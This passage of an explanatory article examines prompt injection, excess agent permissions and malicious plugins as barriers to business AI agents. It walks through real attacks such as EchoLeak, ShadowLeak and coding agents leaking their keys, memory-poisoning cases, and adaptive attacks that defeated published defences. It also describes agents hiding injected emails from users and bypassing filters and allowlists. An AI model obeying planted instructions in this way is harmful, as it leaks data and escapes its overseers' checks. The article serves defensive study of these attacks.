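# Prompt injection, permission errors and malicious plugins as barriers to using AI agents in business

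## How a business agent works and what it has to trust

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a mailbox, a database or a payment system. Businesses want agents that read mail and documents, call internal systems and work without a person watching each step. Four security weaknesses hinder their adoption. An agent can follow instructions that an outsider has planted in something it reads. It often has more access than its task needs. Its add-ons may come from hostile authors, and the software around the model has bugs. All four have older counterparts in computing. The language model is new, and it takes instructions in ordinary language from text that outsiders can add to.

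### The agent loop

An invoice agent in a manufacturer's accounts department, for example, reads email from suppliers, looks up contracts, posts payments and sends mail. Like most agents, it works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 78 papers, divides this loop into six steps.

The agent first receives a system prompt, in which the developer sets standing rules, and a request from the user. Here the rules are to match each invoice to a contract, pay those that match and query those that do not, and the user is a clerk who wants the morning's invoices processed. Some agents then fetch background material from a document store, and some have the model write out a plan. Next the model emits a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function, such as reading new messages in the invoices mailbox. The model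 cannot run the function itself, so ordinary software around it does this and appends the result, here the text of the emails, to everything the model has received so far. The model then processes the longer text and emits another call, perhaps to search for a contract under the supplier's name, then to make a payment, then to send a confirmation email. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of a call.

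That growing text is the context, the model's only source of information apart from its training. The company's rules, the clerk's request and the supplier's email appear in it one after another, separated by markers, but they should not all be trusted equally.

| What enters the context | Who wrote it | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer or the company | Trusted |
| Clerk's request | An employee | Trusted, unless the clerk pastes in text from elsewhere |
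| Supplier emails and attachments | Anyone who has the address | Untrusted |
| Contracts in the company's files | The company and its suppliers | Disputed |
| Other tool results | The connected system, often repeating outside text | Untrusted |
| Add-on instructions and tool descriptions | Whoever published the add-on | As trustworthy as the publisher |

The contracts are hard to classify. Most research treats documents from a company's own store as trusted, according to Wang and colleagues, who prefer to call them partially trusted. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and treats everything except the system prompt and the user's direct input as untrusted, including files, retrieved documents and the agent's own stored memory. The stricter rule seems right for the invoice agent, because suppliers'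 lawyers will have drafted many of the contracts, even though the company stores them.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name on 12 September 2022. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown that a passage submitted for translation could make GPT-3, an OpenAI model, print a phrase of the submitter's choosing instead of a translation. Willison pointed out in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022) that companies were already building products by adding a customer's text to their own prompts.

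In those first examples, the attacker typed into the system directly. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions arrive in content that the system reads while working for someone else. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing chat, among other systems, and named email assistants as a likely target because an attacker can reach one by sending it a message. They compared processing untrusted retrieved text to running a stranger's program.

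This happens because a language model takes its context as a single sequence and predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers put markers around the different parts, but the markers are also text in the sequence. Wang and colleagues trace the effect to attention, the mechanism that gives some earlier parts of a text more weight than others in each prediction. In their account, an injected passage can draw weight from the system prompt to itself. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. The developer instructs the tool to score each CV against the job requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, which turns data into an instruction.

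SQL is the language programs use to query databases. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of a query. Instead of a name, a visitor can type a fragment of SQL that ends the original query early and adds a command, such as one that deletes the customer table. The database receives a single string and parses all of it, with nothing to mark where the programmer's part stopped. A parameterised query prevents this. The program first supplies the query with a gap in it, which fixes the query's structure, and then the visitor's text goes into the gap. The database can treat that text only as a value to look up, whatever it contains.

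Willison hoped for an equivalent, a model with one slot for instructions and other slots for data. A reader replied that one OpenAI model already had separate slots, and that text in the data slot could still hijack it. Four days after naming the attack, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post saying that separate slots looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, to build with existing language model architecture.

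Instructions are hard to separate from data in English because, unlike SQL, English has no formal rules that a parser could use to tell them apart. The sentence "Pay the attached by Friday" can appear in both a system prompt and a supplier's email, and models have learned in training to follow instructions wherever they occur. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that models did not usably separate instructions from data, and that neither careful prompting nor further training reliably made them do so.

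Business work makes the separation even harder, because much of it involves acting on what outsiders write. An agent that ignored every request in its incoming mail would be safe from injection, but it would never pay an invoice, because an invoice is a request for money. Wang and colleagues use the term context-dependent tasks for jobs in which the agent is allowed to decide what to do based on what it finds along the way. They found that many defences and benchmarks largely overlook such tasks.

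Specialists disagree about how useful it is to compare prompt injection with SQL injection. Narisetty and colleagues place prompt injection in an old family of attacks that includes buffer overflows, in which an attacker's data spills into the memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, in which a visitor's text becomes part of a web page's code. They argue that structural changes cured the flaws that engineers did manage to fix, whereas attempts to recognise bad input failed. David C considers the comparison dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection will expect an equally complete cure, and he thinks it quite possible that there will never be one. They all agree that firm limits have to come from ordinary software outside the model.

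### Tool servers, skills and plugins

Few companies write every connection themselves. Many use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to other software, which the AI company Anthropic released as open source in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through this standard. The payment system's vendor might supply one and the contract archive's vendor another, and anyone can build one, according to Anthropic's *What is Model Context Protocol?* (2025). The server also provides plain-language descriptions of its tools, which help the model decide which to call. The Model Context Protocol specification classes descriptions of tool behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and it requires the user's consent before any tool runs. According to the specification, the protocol cannot enforce these principles itself,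 so that work falls to whoever builds the agent application.

A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a task. Anthropic created the format and made it an open standard in December 2025. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* explains how skills load. At start-up, the name and description of every installed skill go into the system prompt. When a task seems to call for a skill, the model reads its main file into the context and opens further files as needed. Scripts can run without their contents entering the context. An invoice-reading skill from a stranger would therefore place a line of the stranger's text among the company's own rules at start-up, and could run code the model had never read. Anthropic advises companies to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others thoroughly.

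Plugins are packages that extend an agent and may bundle skills, scripts and tool connections. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, installing one plugin can add skills, further agents, MCP servers and hooks, which are commands that run automatically at set moments. Users find plugins through marketplaces, and Anthropic lets them add a marketplace from any git repository. Installing a plugin also installs any other plugins it lists as dependencies.

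### Access tokens and the confused deputy

When the invoice agent asks the payment system to move money, it has to prove that it is allowed to. It usually does this with an access token, a credential that the agent's software attaches to the request. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard behind many such tokens, describes the practice they replaced, in which people gave outside applications their passwords and the applications gained far more access than they needed, with no time limit. A token instead has a specific scope and lifetime. The standard makes narrow access possible but leaves the choice to whoever grants it, so a token might allow reading one mailbox for an hour or every mailbox for a year.

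The rule for making that choice is least privilege, which means a program gets only the access its task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. Jerome Saltzer wrote in 1974 that every program and privileged user should operate with "the least amount of privilege necessary to complete the job", as quoted in Seamons's lecture slides.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) gave this failure its name, using a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The operators let the compiler write files in its home directory because it kept usage statistics there. It could also write debugging output to any file the user named. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When one user named the billing file, the operating system checked the compiler's permission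 and allowed the write, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

The user had no right to access that file, and Hardy could find no faulty line in the compiler. The problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its own permission and the user's, and no way to specify which it was using for a given write. A confused deputy is a program with high access that someone without that access tricks into using it on their behalf. Hardy's remedy was to pass the program a file's name and the right to write to it as one inseparable object, which he called a capability. A user with no right to the billing file could not have given the compiler a capability for it.

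The invoice agent is in the compiler's position because it reads what a supplier writes and can post payments from the company's account, which the supplier cannot do. But the compiler took its dangerous input in one place, a file name, while the agent may encounter an instruction in any sentence of any document. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He argues that designers can repair a classical confused deputy, but with a model they can only reduce how often the confusion occurs and how much harm it does.

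### How the weaknesses combine

The harm a prompt injection can do depends on the agent's permissions. An email that looks like a routine invoice might contain a hidden instruction to change the supplier's bank details before paying. If the agent's tokens allow payments only to accounts already on file and don't let it edit supplier records, the attack fails even when the model obeys the instruction. But if the company gave the agent a finance manager's full access to save trouble during set-up, the same email can redirect the payment, and another hidden instruction could have the agent send the contract archive to an outside address. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from an industry association of AI developers, draws the same contrast between a tightly sandboxed agent and one with broad access to files and stored credentials. David C's rule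 for estimating the harm is to assume the worst that an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

Least privilege cannot bring that figure to zero here. The agent's job is to pay suppliers, so even a well-restricted agent can pay a false invoice from a supplier on file. Excess access also does harm without any attacker, as when a clerk asks an innocent question and the agent answers from contracts the clerk has no right to see.

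Even if an agent read no email from strangers, attackers could still reach it through the skills and tools it uses. A malicious skill for reading invoices can carry the same instruction about bank details, presented as guidance the company chose to install. Its scripts may also copy data or tokens directly, without involving the model. The Frontier Model Forum therefore treats a compromised tool as both malicious code and a channel for injection. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with partner agencies in four other countries, outlines a similar scenario in which an attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments.

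Bugs in the agent software can let an attacker bypass the model. If the component that opens PDF attachments has a flaw, a malicious invoice could run code on the machine that stores the payment token. The attacker could then post payments without the model making a tool call.

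## How instructions hidden in content take over an agent

An attacker with no software bug to exploit has to work through the model. The attacker places text where the agent will read it, and the agent retrieves it. The model then treats the text as a command and acts on it, usually through a tool call that sends data out of the company or changes a record. Each of these steps depends on some feature of the target, so an attack can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

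### What each stage requires

The attacker first needs a way to put text where the agent will read it. For the invoice agent, an email address is enough. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) lists attacks on other systems that began with a calendar invitation, a shared document, a ticket in project-tracking software and, for Salesforce's Agentforce, the web form that prospective customers fill in.

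Attackers often hide the text from people as well. They can put it in comments, metadata and other parts of a web page that browsers do not display, or they can shrink ordinary text to nothing, match it to the background colour or position it off the screen. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), an academic survey of the public web, found that about 70% of planted instructions were in parts of the page that no visitor sees, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). But hiding the text matters less when nobody is looking at the page the agent reads, and some attackers leave it visible. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report from Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that plain visible text was the most common method, at 37.8%, and in two of the cases it was in the page's footer.

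Next, the agent has to retrieve the text. An assistant that searches a mailbox usually picks out messages related to the user's question, so the attacker's email has to look relevant to something an employee will ask. A web page has to be easy to find. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns, documented by the security company Zscaler, in which attackers first pushed their sites up the search rankings so that agents would find them. Attackers can skip this step if the agent starts work whenever a new message or file arrives.

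The text must then pass any filter, and the model has to follow it. Brodt and colleagues distinguish prompt injection, which gets the text into the context, from jailbreaking, which gets a model to do something its training or system prompt forbids. An attacker doesn't need a jailbreak if the model would normally carry out the request, such as a payment request to the invoice agent.

The last stage depends on what the agent can reach. To steal data, the agent needs access to something private and a way to send it out, such as an email, a web request or a public comment. Many companies let agents contact only sites on an approved list, but the list can be out of date. In the Agentforce attack, which its discoverers called ForcedLeak, a site address on the list had expired, and an attacker could buy it for $5 and have customer records sent there. A rule against contacting outside sites also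 would not stop an attack that changes records. If the invoice agent edits a supplier's bank details, the change happens entirely inside the company's own systems.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their email, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security found that an outsider could make it leak this material by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw in May, and it became public on 11 June as EchoLeak (vulnerability number CVE-2025-32711). Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) describes the attack step by step, based on Aim's account.

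The attacker could only send email, not log in to the company's systems or query Copilot. The email contained no malware, so ordinary mail filters had nothing to detect. Microsoft also ran a classifier that screened content for injected instructions, but the email got past it because it was worded like a normal business request to the employee who received it.

The attack began only when the employee asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and pulled the email into its context along with internal documents. Following the email's instructions, Copilot put the most sensitive details from that context into the address of a link to the attacker's server. It also followed an instruction not to mention the email, so nothing in the answer showed the employee where the link came from.

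The attack had to get past two more defences. The first removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but it recognised only the usual way of writing a link and missed another valid format. The employee would still have had to click a link, so the researchers had Copilot produce an image instead, which the employee's software automatically requests from the address given. The second defence allowed the Copilot window to load content only from a list of sites, which did not include the attacker's server. However, the list did include a Microsoft Teams service that fetches web addresses on request, and this service passed the request on to the attacker, with the company's data in the address.

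The attack worked even though Copilot could not send email by itself, because the data leaked when the chat window displayed the answer. A company that checks only which tools its agent can call would have missed this route.

EchoLeak is usually called "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click anything. The attack still required the employee to use Copilot, and the attacker could get only what Copilot had retrieved from material the employee was allowed to see. These limits may help explain why the severity scores differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, 2026). Microsoft knew of no use of the flaw against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world exploit of its kind, meaning that it worked on a commercial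 product.

*Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier flaw, from February 2024, that let an email injection make Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link as invisible characters. The attack worked only if the employee clicked the link. Microsoft fixed the flaw in July 2024, and six months later Aim had a version of the attack that needed no click.

ShadowLeak, another 2025 finding, worked similarly against ChatGPT's Deep Research agent when a user had connected it to Gmail. Hidden text in an email made the agent look for sensitive messages and visit a web address that contained their contents. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own network and computers could miss it. OpenAI fixed the flaw in early August 2025, about two months after receiving the report, and there was no evidence of a campaign against the public.

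### Three coding agents that published their own keys

Developers store and discuss code on GitHub, where outsiders can propose a change to a public project (a pull request) or report a problem (an issue). Many teams use a coding agent to review these automatically. The agent runs in GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, often on a machine that also holds the project's access keys.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan disclosed that text in pull requests and issues could make three vendors' agents reveal those keys. Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University helped with the research, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026) reproduces Guan's detailed account of each case.

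| Agent | Where the instructions were | Where the keys appeared | Vendor's response | Bounty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review | Pull request title | A comment on the pull request, and the run's log | Rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10, blocked one command and updated its documentation | $100 |
| Google's Gemini CLI Action | Issue title and comments | A public comment on the issue | Accepted the report | $1,337 |
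| GitHub's Copilot Agent | Hidden text in an issue | A file in a pull request that the agent opened | Closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it | $500 |

In Anthropic's case, the software pasted the title of the pull request directly into the prompt. It also let the agent run any command and gave it every key stored in the software's environment. A title containing instructions could therefore make the agent list those keys and post them as a "security finding". The attacker needed no server, because GitHub carried both the instructions and the stolen keys. Guan named the method "Comment and Control", after the command-and-control servers that criminals use to direct malware.

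GitHub's agent was better protected. A filter removed keys from the environment in which the agent ran commands, a scanner checked its work for anything resembling a key, and a firewall restricted its connections. Guan got past all three. The filter left the keys in other programs on the same machine, which the agent could inspect. The scanner missed the keys when they were encoded as ordinary-looking text. The firewall had to allow connections to GitHub, where the agent delivers its work, so the keys left that way. A person had to assign the issue to Copilot first, but the visible part of the issue looked harmless.

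Only some projects were exposed. By default, GitHub withholds keys from pull requests that come from an outsider's copy of the project, and the attack on Anthropic's tool worked only if a team had changed that setting. Guan describes demonstrations and reports no thefts.

None of the three vendors published a security advisory or registered a CVE number, according to Claw Times, which credits The Register. Anthropic told Guan that its tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", and GitHub called the problem an architectural limitation, which may explain why. Both statements may be fair, but many security teams learn about flaws from advisories and CVE numbers, and a team that followed only those would not have heard about this one. The lack of advisories also matters more here than it would have for EchoLeak, because Microsoft could fix Copilot for everyone on its own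 servers, while the safety of these coding agents depends partly on how each customer has set them up.

### Instructions that persist and spread

An injected instruction normally disappears with the context that contained it, but it can persist in several ways. Most simply, the text stays in the mailbox or document store and takes effect again whenever the agent retrieves it. A more effective method for an attacker is to get the instruction into the agent's long-term memory, which the software adds to every new conversation.

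Brodt and colleagues describe two demonstrations of prompt injection on ChatGPT from autumn 2024. In the first, a web page caused ChatGPT to save instructions in its memory that leaked the user's later conversations. In the second, the saved instruction was to keep checking a GitHub page for new instructions, which let the attacker change the agent's task long after the original injection.

An agent's saved memory can also lead it to run commands it previously refused. Check Point's researchers tested OpenClaw, an agent that people could message through the chat service Discord. At first, the agent refused to run a fake "system update". A user with no special privileges then sent it a series of ordinary messages, and it saved notes about them. Eventually it ranked this user's requests above its own rules and ran the update, which gave the user control of the machine. A company that tests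 only a freshly installed agent would therefore miss this weakness.

Legitimate businesses already use a milder form of this attack to get recommended more often. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft found 50 cases, from 31 companies, of "Summarize with AI" links containing hidden instructions. Clicking a link saved a note in the user's AI memory to treat the company as a trusted source. The same note in the memory of an agent that compares suppliers could influence purchases for months.

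The instruction files that developers keep with a project serve as another kind of memory for coding agents. Claude Code, for example, reads a file called CLAUDE.md at the start of every session and treats it as authoritative. If an attacker gets a line into that file, perhaps inside a larger proposed change, the agent reads that line in every later session. Criminals also use such files to switch off safety rules in their own agents, and Check Point found ready-made versions for sale on criminal forums.

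Injections spread when one agent's output becomes another's input. In a March 2024 experiment, researchers demonstrated Morris II, an email that made an AI assistant copy the email's instructions into the messages it sent, so that the recipients' assistants did the same. Later experiments spread instructions between agents in a single system, and between coding agents through shared code.

In companies that run several agents, an injected instruction can also pass from one agent to another through shared records. Suppose the invoice agent reads a supplier's email and writes a summary of it into the company's supplier records. A week later, a purchasing agent reads the summary. If it still contains the injected instruction, that instruction now looks like trusted text because it is in an internal database, under the company's own name.

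### How far past attacks went

Brodt and colleagues argue that prompt injection has become a way of delivering malware, which they call promptware, and that engineers should analyse it as they analyse other malware. Security teams often divide an intrusion into a "kill chain" of successive stages, each of which gives the defender a chance to stop it. The paper proposes seven:

1. Initial access, when the injected text enters the context.
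2. Privilege escalation, when a jailbreak gets the model past its restrictions.
3. Reconnaissance, when the injected text has the model find out what data and tools are available.
4. Persistence, in memory or in stored documents.
5. Command and control, when the agent fetches new orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement, to other agents, users or systems.
7. Action on the objective, such as stealing data or moving money.

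Most attacks skip stages. The researchers examined 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026 and counted the stages each covered.

| Period | Cases | Two or three stages | Four stages | Five stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 12 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 2025 to January 2026 | 21 | 6 | 9 | 6 |

By these figures, 22 of the 36 cases involved at least four stages, although the paper's abstract gives the number as at least 21. No case involved more than five. Only two attacks controlled an agent remotely through prompts alone. Others used the injection to run code on the victim's machine and then installed ordinary malware, which carried out the rest of the attack.

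The trend shows that researchers now demonstrate attacks with more stages than they did in 2023. It is much weaker evidence about what criminals do, because it comes from a selection of prominent cases, nearly all of them demonstrations. Counting stages can also make an attack sound more elaborate than it was. EchoLeak is counted as having four stages, but its persistence stage consists of an email staying in a mailbox until Copilot retrieves it.

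The kill chain is more useful as a checklist of points where a company can stop an attack. Blocking injected text as it enters the agent is only one of them, and the agent's memory and its connections to other agents need their own protection.

### What real attackers have tried

Several teams have looked for injections planted by people other than researchers. Most searched the public web, which is far easier to inspect than private mailboxes.

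Google published its search in April 2026. Its analysts used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, used the Gemini model to assess whether each passage fitted the page around it, and checked the results by hand. Most of the initial matches came from articles and teaching material about prompt injection. The rest included pranks, requests about how AI should summarise a page, attempts to promote a business and attempts to keep AI systems away. One site directed AI systems to a page that never finishes loading.

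A small number aimed to steal data or delete files, and these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google saw no significant use of the data-theft methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no totals, so the starting number may have been tiny. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media and everything behind a login.

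Consistent with this, the academic survey found roughly 15,300 planted instructions across 1.2 billion web addresses, or about one for every 78,000.

Unit 42 found fewer cases but more harmful aims. Its twelve examples from live sites include pages with instructions for agents to send $5,000 to a PayPal account, buy a pair of running shoes, take out a paid subscription or delete a database. The most elaborate page advertised fake "military glasses" and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advert. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of this working on a deployed ad checker. Across all its detections, the most common aims were making the AI produce irrelevant output (28.6%) and destroying data (14.2%).

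Sewani reported similar finds for the security company Forcepoint in April 2026, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*. The attackers' aims included committing fraud, deleting data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Forcepoint later described the ten payloads as working attacks on real websites, but finding an instruction on a page does not show that any agent obeyed it.

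The two Zscaler campaigns look more like organised crime. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. Both combined hidden instructions with search manipulation, so someone had put effort into getting agents to visit.

Check Point's figures, published in July 2026, come closest to measuring attacks in progress because they are drawn from prompts on their way to AI systems. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of all observed prompts, while detections of short ones stayed roughly level. Check Point interprets this as a rise in indirect injection, because planted instructions usually arrive inside long documents.

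That reading is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the company inferred the type of attack from its length. Check Point notes that agents were also processing more long documents over this period. Some of the increase could also come from harmless text if its detector reacts to articles about prompt injection, as Google's first search did. Check Point, Forcepoint, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler all sell protection against these attacks, which is another reason to want independent figures.

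There is much less evidence of actual losses. Brodt and colleagues give an amount for only one. In November 2024, someone got Freysa, an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency wallet, to hand over $47,000. Freysa was a public game whose players paid to try to do this. The winner wrote to the agent directly, so this was not an indirect injection. Neither Google nor Unit 42 names a company that lost money or data because of the instructions they found.

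Attackers are clearly experimenting, and some want money, but there is little sign so far that they are succeeding against businesses. It is uncertain how reassuring this is, because a successful theft could easily go unnoticed. ShadowLeak's outgoing request never touched the victim's network, and an employee who lost data through EchoLeak would have seen at most a broken image in a chat window.

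## How well models and filters resist injected instructions

An injection works only if the planted text passes any filter and the model then follows it. Developers' first defences screened the text the model reads or trained the model to ignore planted instructions. These defences have improved a great deal, and in some tests the best recent models resist all but a few attempts in a thousand. But none of them is guaranteed to stop every attack, and the success rate of attacks depends heavily on how many times an attacker can try and how well the attack is tailored to the defence.

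### What each defence does

One approach is to train the model to rank instructions by their source. The model learns to tell sources apart by markers in its context and to follow the higher-ranked instruction when two conflict. The company's rule to pay only matched invoices should then outrank a line in a supplier's email. But the ranking is a learned tendency, and the right wording can override it. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model trained this way, in which well-known attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on two benchmarks, where 1 means that every attack works. An attacker can imitate the style of a system prompt, or avoid any visible conflict by presenting the harmful action as a step the user's task requires.

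Developers can also fine-tune a model (continue its training) on examples that contain injections. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions of this. StruQ trains the model to respond to text containing an injection as it would to the clean text. SecAlign trains the model to prefer a good response over a hijacked one. With reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task itself and is rewarded only if it completes the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. All of these rely on the model generalising from the attacks in its training set to new ones.

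This training can make an agent worse at its job, because an agent that learns to distrust anything phrased as a command may abandon a task when a harmless document contains one. A study by He and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model completed 40% of ordinary tasks before training, about 16% after learning to copy clean responses, and 26% to 30% after reinforcement learning. If an invoice agent's completion rate fell this much, clerks would have to do much of the work themselves.

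Marking leaves the model as it is and changes the prompt. Spotlighting adds markers to the text to separate trusted passages from untrusted ones, and the prompt explains what the markers mean. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, so that the model reads the request last. Microsoft combines spotlighting with hardened system prompts and a detector, Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. Marking is weak because the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. Repeating the user's request does not help if an email has convincingly described the attacker's action as part of fulfilling it.

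A detector is a separate program, often a small language model, that reads what goes into or comes out of the agent and flags unsafe text for the software to block. Companies can add a detector without changing the main model, but it judges text by its wording, and a harmful instruction may be worded like ordinary office business, as EchoLeak's was. A stricter setting catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate mail. A detector can also score well on standard benchmarks and still miss many attacks. Narisetty and colleagues report that one detector, Attention Tracker, had a perfect score on such benchmarks but missed 69% of injections on another test, and all of them once the attacker added separator characters.

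Some detectors use a hidden test to check how incoming text affects a model, rather than judging the text's wording. Data Sentinel tells a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector flags the text as having taken control. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise. A tool call that appears in both runs probably came from the text, since the second run didn't include the user's request. Both methods fail if an attacker can write text that passes the test but still takes control in the real run.

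### Twelve defences against adaptive attacks

Researchers have usually tested new defences against a fixed list of older attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs or optimises against a specific defence. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Each attack was a loop in which the attacker proposed candidate texts, tried them on the protected model, scored the results and used the scores to write better candidates. The team ran this loop in four ways. One used the model's internal calculations to choose changes to the text, and another trained a language model to write attacks by reinforcement learning. The third was a genetic search, in which a language model kept rewriting the most promising candidates. The fourth was an online competition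 in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. For each defence, the team picked the method it thought most likely to succeed and gave it plenty of computing power.

| Type | Defence | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting and marking | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% each |
| Prompting and marking | RPO | 98% |
| Training | StruQ | Every case tested |
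| Training | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% each |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| Hidden test | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows how it works |

RPO and Circuit Breakers are defences against jailbreaks, so ten of the twelve results are directly relevant to prompt injection. Several of these defences had looked almost perfect in earlier tests. On AgentDojo, a public set of simulated agent tasks, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two marking methods and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The attack that beat MELON included an instruction to behave harmlessly if the agent was only summarising. Combining several detectors did not stop the adaptive attacks either.

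On a selection of scenarios and defences that both attempted, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human competitors collectively succeeded in all of them. A defence that survives automated testing may therefore still fail against human attackers.

These results show what a well-resourced attacker can do, which is different from what a typical attacker will do. In the detector tests, for example, the search had access to the detector's confidence score after each try. A criminal who emails an invoice agent gets no such feedback, although one with a copy of the same detector could practise on it in private. The researchers warn against ranking the defences by these numbers, because the tests differed. They still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks, which make up most of the injections that Google and others have found on the public web.

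### Whether training on more attacks helps

If training an agent on old attacks doesn't protect it from new ones, developers can keep generating new attacks to train it on, as OpenAI does for the agent in its Atlas browser. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent. Before settling on an attack, the attacking model can try it in a simulator and read the agent's reasoning and actions, which outsiders cannot see in full. In one attack it found, an email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI then trained the agent on attacks it had failed to resist and released the updated version to all Atlas users.

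The protection a model gains from training on such a collection depends on which attacks it contains. In November 2026, He and colleagues reported an experiment with two published attack generators, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both attacked Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each collection, and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had seen. The copy trained on the larger PISmith collection was easier to hijack. The most effective attack against it had a 47.5% success rate, compared with 27.5% for the most effective attack against the other copy.

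The researchers suggest that the generators kept reusing a few tricks. For example, once PISmith's attacks had made an agent obey text claiming that the user's task was already complete, repeating that claim on other tasks could bring more reward than searching for another weakness. Both generators had checks meant to encourage variety, but the checks compared wording, so RL-Hammer could pass its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. Training on thousands of examples might therefore teach an agent to resist only a handful of methods.

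However, the experiment is small, and the two rates correspond to 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The larger collection also produced the weaker agent in two of the other three combinations of model and training method, but the differences in all three were only one or two tasks. Because the two collections came from different generators, the comparison does not isolate the effect of collecting more attacks with the same generator. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen model. Both trained copies had therefore improved, so the result does not show that training backfires.

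PIPETTE, a system built by He and colleagues, rewards an attack generator for finding new methods. Attackers who could revise their text about 250 times per task succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks against the three models tested this way. The PIPETTE-trained Qwen model also completed 65% of ordinary tasks, slightly more than the original's 62%. These were small models, and the result may not hold for the much larger ones that businesses use. It still suggests that a buyer should ask a vendor how many kinds of attack it trained against, since the total number of attacks is not very informative.

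### Why the number of attempts matters

An attacker who fails with one email can send another, and repeated attempts greatly raised the success rate in tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63.0% with a hundred. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* attributes these results to a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Narisetty and colleagues report the same figures and say the tests took place in coding environments.

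These figures can be compared with what would happen if attempts were independent and each succeeded with probability p. All k attempts would then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success would be 1 − (1 − p)^k.

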